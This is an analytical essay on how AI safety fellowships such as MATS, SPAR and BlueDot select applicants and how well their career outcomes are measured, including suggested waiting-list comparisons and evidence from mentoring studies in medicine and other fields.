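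Critics worry that references in AI safety shut out people with different opinions as well as people without contacts. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the setting in which this could happen. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority) have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examine four practices that sustain it: online forums and career advising, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

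The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines smarter than people, and finds forums on the future of AI. These influence the student's choice of career. The student joins a technology company and reads the community's research in the evenings. By the time such a student needs a reference, most of the people who can write one may share the same outlook.

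In an interview on Overthink's *Episode 101*, Ahmed says that many of the people her team looked at had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and that they read the same few books. But the team started from the grants of the FTX Future Fund, set up with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist. This probably led them to the most closely connected part of the field. They also began in 2022, before large numbers of machine learning academics started publishing on safety. The team studied a culture, not hiring decisions, so their work makes the objection plausible but doesn't measure it.

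Insularity may also harm the research. Transformer reports complaints from specialists in language processing that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and so reinvent existing methods. A referee who reads only the same forums as the candidate wouldn't notice the reinvention and might praise the work as original. Transformer also reports that METR has hired people who previously worked at Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and another funder, Longview Philanthropy. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so the outlet had little to gain from raising the subject.

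MATS's records offer a more direct test of whether selection rewards shared views. MATS asks applicants to rank the risks from AI and scores each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* shows that 3.8% of applicants in the lowest-scoring fifth made a list, compared with 15.1% in the highest-scoring fifth.

Someone who has read little about AI safety will do badly on this question, so differences in knowledge may explain part of the gap. But a well-read applicant who disagrees with MATS about which risks are worst gets the same low score as one who guesses. MATS wants to keep the question as a quick screen. It could distinguish ignorance from disagreement by asking applicants to defend their ranking of the risks in a paragraph and grading the argument.

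Other figures make the field look less closed. The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in barely predicted whether they made a list (AUC 0.525). Of the 189 people who made one, 140 (74%) had no referee at an AI safety organisation. Some of the 140 probably had referees who work on safety at universities, so the share of outsiders was probably lower than 74%.

Prior contact with a particular mentor seems to have mattered far more. The applicants included 23 trainees of Neel Nanda, who has a selection process separate from the central one. MATS found that 13 of them (57%) made a list, compared with 19% of all empirical applicants at mentor review. Fourteen of the 23 had failed the central review, but eight of those still made a list. None of the 892 other empirical applicants who failed it and got no second chance made a list.

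This could be favouritism, or Nanda could have learned things about his trainees that an application form doesn't show. Mentors' evaluations of the trainees might help determine which, but not if Nanda writes them himself. An independent assessment of the trainees' finished research would be better evidence.

Women do about as well as men once they apply. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that 8.3% of male applicants and 7.0% of female applicants received an offer or a waiting-list place in summer 2026, a difference well within chance. Women did better than men in two of the three earlier cohorts, and over all four the shares are 8.2% and 7.8%. Most of the gender imbalance arises before selection, since women were only 31% of the 2026 applicants who gave their gender, up from 24% in winter 2024–25. However, the records are incomplete, and for 2026 they cover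 only 107 of the 189 successful applicants.

MATS's comparison does not cover applicants' countries, which may matter more for references. An applicant in Nairobi or Jakarta is less likely to have shared an office with someone a hiring manager in Berkeley knows. Remote programmes such as SPAR can give these applicants a mentor if they get in.

### Work tests and open applications

A work test lets applicants with no one to vouch for them show what they can do. In summer 2026, many of MATS's empirical streams used a test of research taste, in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. Of the 55 people whose answers exceeded expectations, 26 (47%) made a list, compared with 6 of the 50 (12%) whose answers fell below expectations, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. Test results were almost unrelated to the application score (correlation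 0.03), so the test can identify people whom that score underrates.

The mentors seem to have known the test results when they made their lists, which would account for some of the agreement between the two. The people who took the test also had higher application scores on average than those who didn't. Mentor evaluations of the fellows will make it clearer whether the test predicts good research.

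Cheating is a growing problem for take-home tests. MATS flagged 24 of the 393 test-takers for misusing AI, and their average score was 64.2, close to the top group's 64.4. As models get better at research judgement, a good answer will reveal less about the person who submitted it, while a reference from someone who watched the candidate work is harder to fake.

Long tests also favour people with free time. The stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run together set a five-hour engineering test, which 87 applicants completed, for a total of about 435 hours. MATS records six offers from that stream, so applicants spent more than 70 hours on the test for every offer. The stream could waste less of applicants' time by starting with a one-hour test and sending the long one to fewer people.

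Some employers told MATS Research that they would like four-week work trials, which they thought could screen four or five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship. Employers would see the work firsthand and would not need to rely on personal recommendations. But such a trial produces little research, and people with jobs may be unable to leave them for four weeks without knowing whether an offer will follow.

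Open applications let people apply without an introduction, and apply again if they are rejected. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 15.2% of the 567 people who had applied before got onto a list in summer 2026, compared with 6.2% of the 1,633 new applicants. These figures show that rejection doesn't permanently bar an applicant. They don't show that a given person's chances improve by this much, because those who return are probably more determined than those who give up.

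Among empirical applicants at mentor review, 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of new ones made a list, although their application scores were nearly the same. Returning applicants may have improved in ways the formula doesn't measure, or some mentors may have remembered them. If mentors did remember them, an open application is also a slow way to become known to mentors.

A different remedy is to make reputation matter less when people judge research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a written code that would require researchers to document their work and publish its materials, so that outsiders could check their claims. This would help unknown researchers whose results are sound, but it would help less with hiring, since employers also want to know how someone behaves when an experiment fails.

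### Standardised mentor evaluations

Employers also suggested that every fellow leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers could then compare the evaluation of a fellow who had a little-known mentor with those of other fellows.

Emergency medicine has used such a form since the 1995–96 application season. *A 30-year History of the Emergency Medicine Standardized Letter of Evaluation* (Hegarty, Hegarty and colleagues, 2025) describes how it changed. In 2012 its designers changed its name from a recommendation to an evaluation, replaced many adjectives with comparisons against other students, and limited comments to 250 words. Some letter writers kept altering the form until an electronic version prevented this in 2016. Selection committees read the standardised letters faster than ordinary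 ones and agreed more about what they meant. Other specialties have since adopted similar forms, including urology in 2026, according to *The Society of Academic Urology* (2026).

The form did not end generous marking. Writers give higher ratings when they are inexperienced, write few letters, or assess students from their own institution. Researchers have also found bias by sex and race in parts of the form. Ratings became less lenient when each was set to the middle of the scale by default and writers saw a warning if they picked an extreme.

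For years, there was little evidence that the ratings predict performance, but national data presented in 2025 linked them to residents' later assessments and to whether they finished their training. *From Evaluation to Elevation*, however, found the ratings of limited use for identifying future chief residents. A similar form might therefore help AI safety employers more with choosing contributors than with finding future research leads.

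Generous mentors would be a bigger problem in AI safety than they are in medicine. A MATS cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so an average mentor would need about eight cohorts to evaluate ten people. Until then, an employer could hardly tell whether an 8 from that mentor was high praise. Research managers see more fellows, so they could add a second score for comparison.

Separate marks for separate qualities may also add less than employers hope. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single factor, overall impression, accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in its four marks. If the marks were unrelated, no single factor would account for more than about 25%. A second factor accounts for another 21% to 23%, so the marks are not entirely redundant.

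Those scores came from mentors who were not writing for employers. If a low score could keep a fellow from getting a job, mentors would probably give fewer low scores. The form would also be available only to people who had won a place with a mentor. If employers came to expect the form from every candidate, people the fellowships had rejected would find it harder to get hired than they do now.

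## What is known about outcomes

Most people who finish an AI safety fellowship seem to go on working in the field. The usual estimate is about 80%, which comes from alumni surveys, a search of online profiles and the programmes' own publicity. But apparently no programme has published what happened to the applicants it narrowly turned away, so it is unclear how many of the 80% would have worked in the field without a fellowship.

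### What MATS alumni report

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those 72, 78% were working on alignment.

The 78% of respondents who worked on alignment were about 56 of the roughly 157 alumni whom MATS asked. The share among all alumni was therefore between 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, and 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but successful alumni are more likely to answer, so the true share was probably below 78%. If half of those who did not reply worked on alignment, the share was 63%.

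When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS repeated its claim that 80% of people who graduated before 2025 are working in AI safety, but a MATS forum post applied the figure to all alumni. The narrower claim is safer, because many recent fellows are still in a funded extension and it is unclear whether MATS counts them as working in the field.

*Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses 106 of the 123 replies to the 2025 survey. About 75% of respondents from the older cohorts had published something since their fellowship, compared with about 36% of those from the two most recent cohorts. The recent cohorts had had little time to publish, so the difference probably doesn't mean that MATS is getting worse.

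MATS also asked these alumni how the programme had helped them.

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

According to MATS's written summary, connections and CVs dominate the 126 answers, although skill is the most common single answer. The summary makes more sense if CVs, connections and references are counted together, since they make up 75 of the answers. The field clearly gains when a fellow becomes a better researcher, but a stronger CV alone may mainly move the fellow ahead of someone else who wanted the same job. Still, people may remember the introduction that led to a job more easily than a gradual improvement in how they design experiments.

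### Asking people to guess their own counterfactual

In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The survey also found that 10% of alumni said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

The figure MATS quotes combines "possibly" with "probably", although "possibly" is a much weaker claim. Respondents also had to imagine what would have happened without MATS, including which other programme might have accepted them and whether they would have kept trying. Some may give MATS too much credit out of gratitude, while others may prefer to think they would have succeeded without help, so the answers could overstate or understate the programme's effect.

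Founders can sometimes be more specific. Kidd quotes Marius Hobbhahn as saying that the safety lab Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. That could well be true, for instance if he found his colleagues there. But AI Safety Camp also cites Hobbhahn's publications as an example of what its alumni have achieved, so both programmes count him among their successes.

BlueDot Impact tried to reduce the guesswork by using what people had written before they took its course. It offered places on its 2022 AI alignment course to 342 people and judged that 18 of them were already working on AI safety. Two years later, 123 people, or 37% of the cohort, were working on it roughly full-time. Of the 105 newcomers, 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied. BlueDot estimates that these 20 would not be in the field without the course, and that it helped the other 85 find good roles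 sooner or do better in them.

The headline figure therefore falls from 37% to about 6% if only the 20 are counted. The course cost £440 a student, which works out to about £1,200 for each person who now works in the field and £7,500 for each of the 20. Even the higher figure is low, though it leaves out whatever other programmes later spent on the same people.

The estimate of 20 could be too high, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and drew a lot of attention to AI, so some of the 20 might have become interested without BlueDot. It could also be too low, because some of the 85 had only tentative plans and might have dropped them without BlueDot. Data on people who applied but did not get an offer could have helped settle this, but there were only about 108 of them, and BlueDot's analysis does not include their later outcomes.

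### An independent search of 647 profiles

One researcher avoided the problem of unanswered surveys by looking up the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, 118 from GovAI (which works on AI governance) and 84 from ERA. About 80% were still in AI safety.

This agrees with MATS's own figure, which is somewhat reassuring, although a third of the profiles came from MATS. The researcher produced the result quickly, using AI tools to extract the data, and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. A person who studies the reliability of language models at a university could therefore count or not, depending on who was judging. The sample also included people who were still in a fellowship. If there were 60 of them and all were counted as in the field, excluding them would lower the share only to 78%, so the lack of a formal definition is the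 bigger worry.

About 30 of the people (4.5%) worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams, a group that reports of outcomes rarely separate.

Some programmes measure what their participants produce rather than where they go next. Business Today reports that Anthropic said more than 80% of its earlier fellows produced papers or other public work.

The profiles also show that 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the fellowship in question and 72 did one afterwards. ERA's alumni were about twice as likely to have done another fellowship afterwards (20.2%) as before (9.5%), while MATS alumni were more likely to have done one before (15.1%) than afterwards (6.9%). ERA seems to be partly a step towards other programmes, even though it is selective itself.

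The researcher was surprised that 11% of people who finished a fellowship designed to lead to a job went on to another fellowship. One reader was less concerned, because some people need three months of funding and mentoring to change career and others need six. That seems right for many of them. But people in a second fellowship are counted as still working in AI safety, so the first fellowship looks successful before any employer has hired them.

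### Kairos's review of its own results

Before it announced its $50 million grant, Kairos carried out what it called a shallow retrospective. An AI agent searched for people from its past programmes who now worked full-time on AI safety. Staff then checked each one by hand and kept only those at organisations that met a fairly strict standard, which left around 80 people.

Kairos considers this count conservative, and the manual check makes it more believable than a survey. But Kairos does not report the total number of participants. SPAR's autumn 2025 and spring 2026 rounds alone had room for about 525 people, so the 80 are probably under 15% of everyone who has taken part. That is not necessarily a poor result, since many participants were students or had only just finished.

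Kairos attributes a large fraction of these careers mainly to its own work because it works with people at an early stage, many of the 80 had contact only with its programmes, and it surveys participants before and after them. The second reason makes it unlikely that other programmes deserve the credit, but it doesn't rule out the influence of friends, books or the news. Kairos itself reports that many applicants cite recent events, such as the appearance of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, as the cause of their interest.

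Kairos also believes that its most promising participants now start useful work within about five to nine months, compared with its earlier estimate of one to three years. It attributes this mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, which has led some people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. If so, the people Kairos rejected may also be starting sooner. A survey could reach many of them, since SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier.

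### The assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp has much less money. Its organisers ran the ninth edition without funding, with 130 participants working on 26 projects. They commissioned an assessment from Arb Research while appealing for donations. AI Safety Camp reported that Arb's preliminary estimate was one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 the camp received.

That compares well with the $40,800 MATS needs for one additional fellow, whether or not the fellow stays in the field. But Arb warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so those who became much more active afterwards may have done so without it. If only a third of them needed the camp, the cost per additional researcher rises to between $36,000 and $90,000.

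Arb, which produced the field's best-known external evaluation, was not fully independent of the programme either. AI Safety Camp paid for the work and lists Arb among the organisations that grew out of conversations at the camp. These ties don't make the estimate wrong, and the organisers deserve credit for publishing the full assessment, including its least flattering figure.

Readers of the appeal disagreed about what Arb should have counted. One objected that the number of new researchers is a poor measure because a few people do most of the valuable research. This reader found only two papers from camp projects dated 2022 or later. An organiser replied that most of the benefit comes from what participants learn and later do elsewhere. The organisers had also asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni about how much the camp had mattered, which could show how the camp helps but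 not how often.

A donor who had attended AI Safety Camp two years earlier thought there was a good chance he would never have become an AI safety researcher without it. He believed that four of the six people on his team at Apollo Research had been to one. That is a high share, but it only counts people who had already succeeded in entering the field. The camp later reported more modest results for its participants as a whole. Alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations after at least ten editions, one of which had 130 participants.

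Like any study of past cohorts, the assessment may also not reflect how the program performs now. A Long-Term Future Fund reviewer had been happy with the early grants to the camp but thought its project leaders had since become markedly weaker, and so gave the earlier results little weight. MATS and SPAR have grown so much that their older results may be a poor guide too.

### The 2026 audit of 17 programmes

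In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes reviewed what 17 of them had published about their results. The 17 included MATS, SPAR, BlueDot, ERA, ARENA, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's fellowship. The specialist used AI to find the claims, then checked every figure against the programme's own page.

| What the auditor looked for | Programmes that had published it |
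|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 of 17 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 of 17 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 of 17 |
| The response rate for the survey behind an outcome claim | 2 of 17 |
| Caveats alongside the main figure | 2 of 17 |

The first row matters most. Programmes that mentioned the counterfactual had only asked participants what they thought would have happened without the programme. Yet all 17 score applicants numerically, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so each could have followed up the people it nearly accepted. The auditor estimated total spending on such programmes at $70 million or more, but acknowledged that most are small, busy and run by people with no training in evaluation.

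Some of the most impressive figures appeared in advertising. LASR Labs, another research fellowship, told potential applicants that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security, but had published no report to support this. Talos, a policy fellowship, gave its figure of 70% in an appeal for donations and included the underlying numbers, 58 people out of 83. BlueDot advertised that 25% of graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, without defining such a role or giving the number of graduates. Its analysis of the 2022 course was much more careful.

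The auditor concluded that the best-funded programmes shared the fewest details. BlueDot's advertising and AI Safety Camp's openness fit this pattern, but MATS is among the best funded and the auditor called it one of the most transparent. Kidd suggested a simpler explanation for the camp's openness, that it needed an outside assessment because its fundraising was going badly. Programmes with secure funding had less reason to pay for one.

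The auditor also pointed out that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and thought people that keen would probably have entered the field anyway. That conclusion goes too far, since someone might offer to work unpaid for a good mentor because they have failed to find one elsewhere.

The audit's more important argument is that, as with the job board, an employer might have hired someone equally good without the programme. Comparing accepted and rejected applicants cannot test this. The auditor found that only 80,000 Hours had come close to testing it, in its review of headhunting placements. In the discussion that followed, the auditor suggested asking employers, when they hire someone, who the other finalists were and what they would have done without this candidate. This would take one question, and the answer would not depend on anyone's memory of a fellowship two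 years earlier.

### How programmes and funders replied

Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had carried out several very detailed, unpublished investigations of MATS's results, and had probably done the same for its other large grantees. Comparisons may therefore exist even though none have been published. But applicants, smaller donors and other programmes cannot learn from unpublished analyses, and outsiders cannot check whether those analyses used a comparison group.

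Critics added that a funder has the different task of choosing the best available grants, which it can do without knowing how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. Someone at another funding platform wished Coefficient Giving would at least publish the rough calculations behind its grants of more than $10 million. Coefficient has said it is considering a project to set common standards for tracking results.

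Kidd at first doubted that an independent analysis would be better than Coefficient's, because few evaluators have the expertise to judge this research, but he later clarified that he would prefer one from a capable outside team. He also pointed to MATS's aim of bringing people into the field faster. Measuring that also requires a comparison group, to estimate how quickly people would have entered without the programme.

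A commenter who works in global health proposed that MATS select fellows at random from its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that highly capable AI might be only a few years away, so a weaker cohort could be a serious loss, and that the most valuable results take 6 to 18 months to appear. He also argued that mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows and might leave if MATS overruled them.

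The point about mentors is the strongest of these, but a limited lottery could avoid most of the problem. A mentor could pick the clear favourites as usual and draw lots only for the last place, among candidates they would be happy to supervise. Little should be lost if the ranking near the cutoff is mostly noise, and some evidence that it is comes from outside MATS's own records. When one senior researcher reassessed 60 junior researchers after some time, the average rating had barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who turned out best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

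Someone from ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, raised a different problem. They expect the best three people in a group of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and a comparison of applicants near the admission cutoff would leave those three out. The auditor answered that the best people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither had data on this. Such a comparison could still help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but would not be enough to decide whether the programme should exist.

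Others pointed out that selection can itself be useful, because an employer who sees MATS on a CV has less searching to do. The auditor agreed, but if selection were the main benefit, programmes could provide it much more cheaply by sharing test results, without paying for three months of housing and computing.

In response to the audit, ML4Good, which was not among the 17, published an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate, an attempt to allow for people who did not reply, the full cost per outcome, and measures chosen before the alumni survey. It has no comparison group, though ML4Good hopes to add one for its next cohort. Kidd said that MATS was working on a new impact analysis but did not say whether it would follow up rejected applicants.

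### A comparison MATS could make with its existing records

The auditor prefers regression discontinuity, which compares people who scored just above the admission cutoff with people who scored just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike, so if the share who later work in AI safety jumps at the cutoff, the programme probably caused the jump.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the score cutoff would work badly at MATS, where the application score mostly decides only whose applications the mentors read. Of the 804 people who reached mentor review for summer 2026, 126 received an offer, and those who barely passed the cutoff were probably less likely than average to get one. If 5% of them won a place, and a place raised the chance of an AI safety career by 10 percentage points, the jump at the cutoff would be half a percentage point, which is too small for any realistic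 sample to detect.

The waiting list, with its 63 people whom at least one stream had wanted, is a better place to look. Suppose that 18 months after the decision, 80% of the people with offers and 70% of those on the waiting list work full-time on AI safety. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone would typically move it, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 126 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 63) ≈ 0.068

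or about 7 percentage points. The 10-point difference is only about one and a half times as large, so a single cohort could not show that it was real. The table shows what happens if MATS pools several cohorts of the same size.

| Cohorts | Standard error | 95% confidence interval for the difference | Chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 points | −3 to 23 points | 31% |
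| 3 | 3.9 points | 2 to 18 points | 72% |
| 5 | 3.0 points | 4 to 16 points | 91% |

Three cohorts could therefore be enough, though they would miss a true difference of 10 points more than a quarter of the time. Detecting an effect of 5 points would take about 13 cohorts. A result that might be due to chance would not show that MATS had no effect, though one commenter worried that readers would draw that conclusion.

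MATS could use earlier applicants instead of waiting for the summer 2026 fellows. It has selection records going back to at least winter 2024–25, and those applicants heard its decision about two years ago. SPAR could learn even more from a single round. It expects to accept over 500 of its 6,000 latest applicants and already sends a separate letter to the top 10% of those it rejects. If each group had 500 people, and 15% of one and 10% of the other later worked in the field, the standard error of the difference would be only about 2 percentage points.

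A study comparing MATS alumni with people on its waiting list would need to treat both groups alike. Alumni are easier to trace because MATS's website has profiles of them, and anyone the search missed would look like someone who had left the field. A researcher could limit bias by publishing the definition of success in advance and having someone judge each career without knowing which group the person was in. MATS would also need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data, since they supplied it for a different purpose.

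### What would still differ between the groups

Mentors ranked the people with offers higher, so part of the 10-point difference would be a selection effect. MATS could adjust for application scores, but not for whatever a mentor noticed in an interview. It could also compare the last person each stream accepted with the first it put on the waiting list, although this would leave far fewer people. Comparing people within the same stream would be fairer, because one stream's second choice may be a stronger researcher than another's first.

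Some people on the waiting list later get places, either because someone declines or because they apply again. The usual approach is to keep everyone in the group to which the original decision assigned them, and to correct for the mixing afterwards. Counting the late entrants as fellows would make the waiting list look worse and MATS look better, because they are probably among the strongest or most determined people on the list.

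For example, suppose 90% of the people offered a place in MATS eventually take part, as do 20% of those on the waiting list, a difference of 70 percentage points. If the share who later work on AI safety is 7 points higher among those with offers, the estimated effect of taking part is 7 divided by 0.70, or 10 points. This assumes that an offer helps only people who take it up, which may not be quite true if some who decline mention the offer to employers.

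Some people on the waiting list will join ERA, Anthropic's fellowship or a university lab, so, as in the school example, the comparison would measure only the gain over the next-best option. Equal results in the two groups could mean that fellowships make no difference or that several of them work equally well. Kidd has argued that for many applicants the realistic alternative is to seek a grant, move to a city with many researchers and hope that a mentor answers their emails. Tracking what people on the waiting list do next would show how often this happens.

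Programmes sometimes help the applicants they reject. Horizon's career accelerator invites its best rejected applicants to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington and recommends them through talent lists. This help would make the accelerator's effect look smaller in a comparison between participants and rejected applicants.

If MATS mostly helps people get AI safety jobs sooner, fellows might be well ahead of people on the waiting list after 18 months and level with them after three years. A single comparison would make the programme look either very effective or useless, depending on when it took place. Recording the month in which each person started their first AI safety job would show how much time the fellows had gained.

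## Controlled studies of mentoring and advice in other fields

AI safety programmes have not published comparisons between their participants and the applicants they rejected, but researchers in other fields have followed people who received advice or mentoring alongside similar people who did not. Together, these studies cover steps from a first advice call to a permanent university post. Several report large effects, though rarely in conditions similar to a three-month AI safety fellowship.

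### Two randomised trials of career advice

Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work that benefits animals, ran one trial of advice calls and another of an online course. The calls lasted about an hour and were similar in style to those of 80,000 Hours. The course took about nine weeks and was similar to BlueDot's introductory courses. The charity publicly registered its plans in advance, which made it harder to pick the most favorable outcome afterwards.

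The charity randomly invited 68 of the 134 people who applied for a call, and 62 took it up. It also randomly invited 161 of the 321 applicants to the course, but only 42 completed all of it. The applicants who weren't invited formed the control groups and got an apology by email. Because invitations were random, the groups should have been similar at the start, so the trials avoid the selection effect that makes alumni surveys hard to interpret.

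Six months after people applied, the charity asked both groups about their attitudes, career plans, what they had done about their careers, and how much good they now expected those careers to do. Among people who gave usable answers, it compared those it had invited with those it had not, whether or not they had used the service.

People invited to a call reported taking more action than the control group. For example, the share who said they had found a new role in which they could do more for animals was about 10 percentage points higher. They also expected their careers to do slightly more good, by about a quarter of a point on the answer scale. The course mainly changed people's plans, both for the long term and for their next job application. Neither the call nor the course had much effect on attitudes.

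The charity warns against taking the figure of a new role for one person in ten literally, because few of the differences on individual questions were statistically significant, though that would be an excellent result for an hour's conversation. The calls trial was also small. If 30% of one group and 40% of the other had found a new role, the standard error of the difference would have been about 8 percentage points, even if everyone had replied. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and 80,000 Hours holds 350 calls in about three months.

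Dropout is a worse problem. Many people never answered the second survey, and David Reinstein, who gave feedback on the studies, pointed out that more of them were in the control groups. He recalled that the people who remained also differed in traits that the services could not have affected.

Suppose that each group has 100 people, and that 30 in each find a new role whether or not they are offered a call. If 70 of the invited people reply to the survey, including 24 who found a role, the measured rate is 34%. If only 50 of the control group reply, including 12 who found a role, the measured rate is 24%. The call would then seem to have raised the rate by ten percentage points when it had no effect. Dropout could also hide a real effect, for instance if only the most determined people in the control group answer a survey from the charity that turned them away.

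Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers therefore calls its evidence of benefit tentative. It finds some reassurance in a check of LinkedIn profiles 7.5 to 13 months after people applied, which looked promising for both services and did not depend on who answered a survey. But the ratings were subjective, and Reinstein recommended repeating the check with a rater who did not know which group each person was in.

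The charity guessed that the course was slightly better value, because the calls took about 3.5 times as much staff time per applicant. Reinstein seems right that the trials could not support much of a comparison between the two services, since different kinds of people had applied for each.

The results of the calls trial apply fairly well to 80,000 Hours, which offers similar calls to people who also tend to know about effective altruism already. The main difference is that 80,000 Hours selects callers more strictly. Animal Advocacy Careers suspected, partly from its own analysis of the data, that the calls most helped people who were keen to help animals but new to effective altruism. If the same is true in AI safety, advisers who prefer callers already familiar with the field's ideas may be turning away some of the people they could help most.

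### Undergraduate research programmes

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds programmes that give students from underrepresented groups a mentor, research experience with a faculty member, money and help applying for a doctorate. These programmes resemble an internship at CHAI, but can last much longer. Woodcock, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening participation*, followed 743 students from 2005 to 2025 to find out whether two of the programmes, RISE and MARC, led more of them to complete a doctorate.

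Students were not randomly assigned, so the researchers matched participants with students outside the programmes on 11 characteristics covering grades, subject, background and interest in a research career. About 20% of RISE participants earned a doctorate, compared with 10% of their matches. For MARC, which takes honours students, the shares were 34% and 15%. The 95% confidence intervals for these differences, estimated from the group sizes, are roughly 4 to 16 percentage points for RISE and 5 to 33 for MARC, which had only 68 participants in the study.

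The outcome data are unusually good. The researchers checked degrees against national records and established the outcome for all but 32 of 775 eligible students, so they avoided most of the dropout that undermined the advice trials.

The matching is less convincing. MARC participants had average grades of 3.57, against 3.39 for their matches, and were somewhat more set on a research career. After adjusting for both differences, Woodcock and colleagues still found that participation about doubled the odds of a doctorate (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one). They mistakenly convert this into a 67% likelihood of completion, though only about 22% of all participants finished a doctorate. A larger worry is that participants had won a competitive place, whereas the matched students may never have applied for one. Students with the same grades and stated interest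 in research can still differ in how actively they seek out research opportunities.

Selection therefore probably explains part of the doubling, but it would have to be strong to explain all of it. The result suggests that research experience can bring people into research who would otherwise have done something else. The effect of a single summer is less clear. *Efficacy of Early Exposure Medical Programs for Underrepresented Students*, a 2026 review of programmes that introduce students to medicine, found better results from longer ones, although much of its evidence was short-term and self-reported.

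Nearly four in five participants never earned a doctorate, despite strong interest and years of support. AI safety fellowships report that about 80% of alumni stay in the field. This may be partly because the fellowships recruit people much later, when most have already decided what they want to do.

### Doctors who trained at the National Institutes of Health

The best evidence on a full-time mentored programme comes from one the NIH ran during the Vietnam War, which brought young doctors to its campus in Bethesda, Maryland, for two or three years of research under its scientists. This counted as military service, so many doctors with little interest in research applied to avoid the war. About 20% of eligible graduates applied in 1963, and by some accounts close to 80% did in 1971.

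Historians had thought the records of the rejected applicants were lost, until an archivist found boxes of index cards in 2015. Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2020), in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, used the cards to trace 3,075 men who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975. Of these, 1,929 attended the programme and 1,146 did not. Those who did not attend are much like the people on the MATS waiting list, because they had applied and passed a first screen. The researchers lost track of only 13 people.

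After training, 69% of the attendees and 46% of the others took research jobs. To adjust for selection, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each man's chance of attending from his medical school, publications and other records. They gave more weight to people whose admission result was unlikely, such as a rejected applicant with an excellent record. This reduced the difference from 23 percentage points to 17. In their summary, they describe attendees as twice as likely to choose research, but that refers to the odds, not the probability. Attendees also later published about 68% more papers than comparable applicants.

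The study is large enough that chance is a minor concern. The main doubt is whether interviewers noticed promise that isn't in the records. They didn't find it easy to choose. One member of the selection committee recalled that few applicants had done any research, and Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, believed he got in partly because his interviewer liked books. The effect on publications was at least as large among applicants who had published nothing, for whom interviewers had the least evidence. Azoulay and colleagues calculated that unrecorded differences would have to matter more than the recorded ones to explain away the effects on research output.

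The draft lottery randomly gave some men a stronger reason than others to seek a place. The researchers could not use it to settle the question, however, because a man's lottery result did not predict whether he attended.

Some of the rejected doctors trained in research elsewhere, and attendees spent only about six months longer in training than they did. The study therefore mostly measures the gain over the next-best option, as a study of the MATS waiting list would. The effect on publications was smaller in the programme's later years, and Azoulay and colleagues think the most likely reason is that good training had become available elsewhere. The same may be happening in AI safety, because an applicant whom MATS rejects in 2026 has far more alternatives than one it rejected in 2022.

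An AI safety fellowship would probably have a smaller effect than the NIH programme did. Doctors who stayed at the NIH for three years published 106% more than those who never went, while those who stayed for two published 49% more. The NIH presumably kept the more promising trainees for longer, so the difference overstates the benefit of the third year, but even two years is eight times as long as the main MATS programme. The NIH also had perhaps the best medical research campus in the world, and the draft filled it with talented people. Azoulay and colleagues warn that nobody knows how far one could dilute the experience before the effect faded.

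Applicants' motivation may matter even more. A doctor who applied to the NIH to avoid Vietnam could easily have spent his life treating patients. Anthony Fauci, who later ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, thought he would otherwise have had a practice in Manhattan. Most people who apply to MATS already want to do AI safety research, so a fellowship is less likely to change what they do. The NIH result is more relevant to efforts to recruit people who had not considered the field, such as Arkose's calls to machine learning researchers.

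### Which mentor a student gets

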